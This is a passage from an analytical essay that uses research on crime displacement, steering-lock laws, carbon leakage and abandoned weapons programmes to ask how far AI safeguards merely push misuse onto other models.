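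Those percentages are shares of the checks and don't measure how much crime moved. Only 13 of the evaluations had enough data to compare the size of the effects. In those cases, when crime moved to nearby areas, the increase there was usually smaller than the reduction in the protected area. For example, if burglaries on an estate fell from 200 a year to 100 and those in the surrounding streets rose from 300 to 330, some crime would have moved, but there would be 70 fewer burglaries a year overall.

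The benefits of a measure can spread beyond the area it covers because offenders don't know exactly where it ends. A burglar who has heard about new cameras may avoid the whole neighbourhood. AI safeguards could have a similar effect if people who hear of others losing their accounts assume that every chatbot would report them, though nobody seems to have measured this.

These encouraging results may be overstated, because most researchers look for displacement in the surrounding streets and can miss a burglar who drives across town or turns to fraud. *Place-Based Interventions at Scale* (Blattman et al., 2021) reports an experiment in Bogotá that was better placed to detect such movement because it covered nearly 2,000 streets. More policing and cleaner streets seemed to push property crime elsewhere, but murder and rape may have fallen overall. Motive may explain the difference, since people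 who steal for a living have a reason to find another target and people who turn violent in an argument usually don't.

Rules on steering locks show how a partial restriction can differ from a complete one. West Germany made the locks compulsory on all cars, old and new, in the early 1960s, and thefts fell sharply. Britain required them only on new cars from 1971. *Crime as Opportunity* (Mayhew et al., 1976) found that new cars' share of thefts in London fell from about a fifth in 1969 to a twentieth in 1973. But thieves took more old cars instead, and the total number of thefts hardly changed at first. British thieves still had plenty of cars without locks to choose from, much as a user blocked by one AI model has other models.

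The crime reviews probably understate how readily serious AI offenders would move to open-weight models. A thief in London still had to find an unlocked car and risk arrest in the street, while someone who switches models takes no comparable risk. Physical distance also protects many neighbourhoods from displaced crime, but it doesn't hinder anyone online. The reviews are more relevant to casual offenders, such as the people who used Grok to undress people in photographs.

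### Technologies that nobody built

All five cases became well known, partly because somebody complained or broke a promise. Restraint that worked is less well documented. States have begun or seriously considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes, and abandoned most of them. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up radiological weapons, which would have scattered radioactive dust, even though an attempt to ban them by treaty had failed. Edward Teller, the physicist behind the American hydrogen bomb, proposed a bomb with a yield of ten gigatons, about 670,000 times that of the Hiroshima bomb, but nobody built it.

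Historians probably undercount cases of restraint. An abandoned proposal may survive only in a secret file or a footnote, while people remember the weapons that were used. People also tend to assume afterwards that an unbuilt technology could never have worked, or that if it had, governments would have raced to build it. But English investors neglected mechanical sawmills for a long time, even though the technology worked, because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned it.

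The record may also overstate how often restraint succeeds. States that break their promises hide the evidence, so some apparent cases of mutual restraint may be secret races. If the Soviet Union had survived and nobody had defected to the West, historians might now describe the Biological Weapons Convention as a success.

Many abandoned projects were also easier to give up than AI. Nuclear-powered aircraft and giant bombs needed years of spending before they could be of any use, and few customers would have wanted them, whereas AI developers can sell each improvement as they go. In other cases, governments lost interest because of cost, politics or a better alternative, so they gave up little by stopping. The many unbuilt technologies show that people don't always build whatever they can, but this is much weaker evidence about what rivals do when one developer holds back from something profitable.

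### When displacement was small, partial or severe

Much of the difference between the cases depends on how good the substitute was and how hard it was to get. A simple example shows how the two interact. Suppose that offenders expect to gain anything from 0 to 100 units from a crime, with every amount equally common, and that the harm they do is proportional to their gain. When a restriction blocks the usual method, an offender switches if the gain from the substitute is greater than the trouble of switching. The table gives the share of the original harm that returns.

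| Trouble of switching | Substitute just as good | Substitute half as good |
|---|---|---|
| 5 units | Almost 100% | 50% |
| 30 units | 91% | 32% |
| 60 units | 64% | 0% |

With a perfect substitute and 30 units of trouble, 30% of offenders give up, but they caused only 9% of the harm. Inconvenience alone mainly stops the offenders who do the least harm. It prevents much more harm when the substitute is also worse.

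Displacement was small where the restriction covered nearly all the options or where offenders had acted on impulse, as with West German steering locks and much ordinary crime prevention. It was partial where substitutes existed but rivals needed time and money to expand, as most models of carbon leakage assume. In Europe's carbon market, displacement was too small to detect, partly because the restriction was mild.

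Displacement was most severe where the restriction covered only some suppliers and a substitute of nearly equal quality was already available. London's car thieves could steal older cars, power companies near the north-eastern states had spare generating capacity, and determined buyers of strong encryption could find dozens of foreign products. Even in these cases, the harm at worst returned to about its old level. Where a restriction did more damage than that, or plausibly could have, there was also a second problem, such as export rules leaving honest people with weak encryption or, in Babiker's model, production moving to dirtier factories.

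Determined governments fit this pattern less well, because they don't simply adopt an existing substitute. Stalin's and Brezhnev's governments built their own weapons, for reasons that had little to do with whether the other side held back. Their beliefs about the other side's secret work mattered more, and in the case of biological weapons, neither side could check those beliefs by inspecting the other's laboratories.
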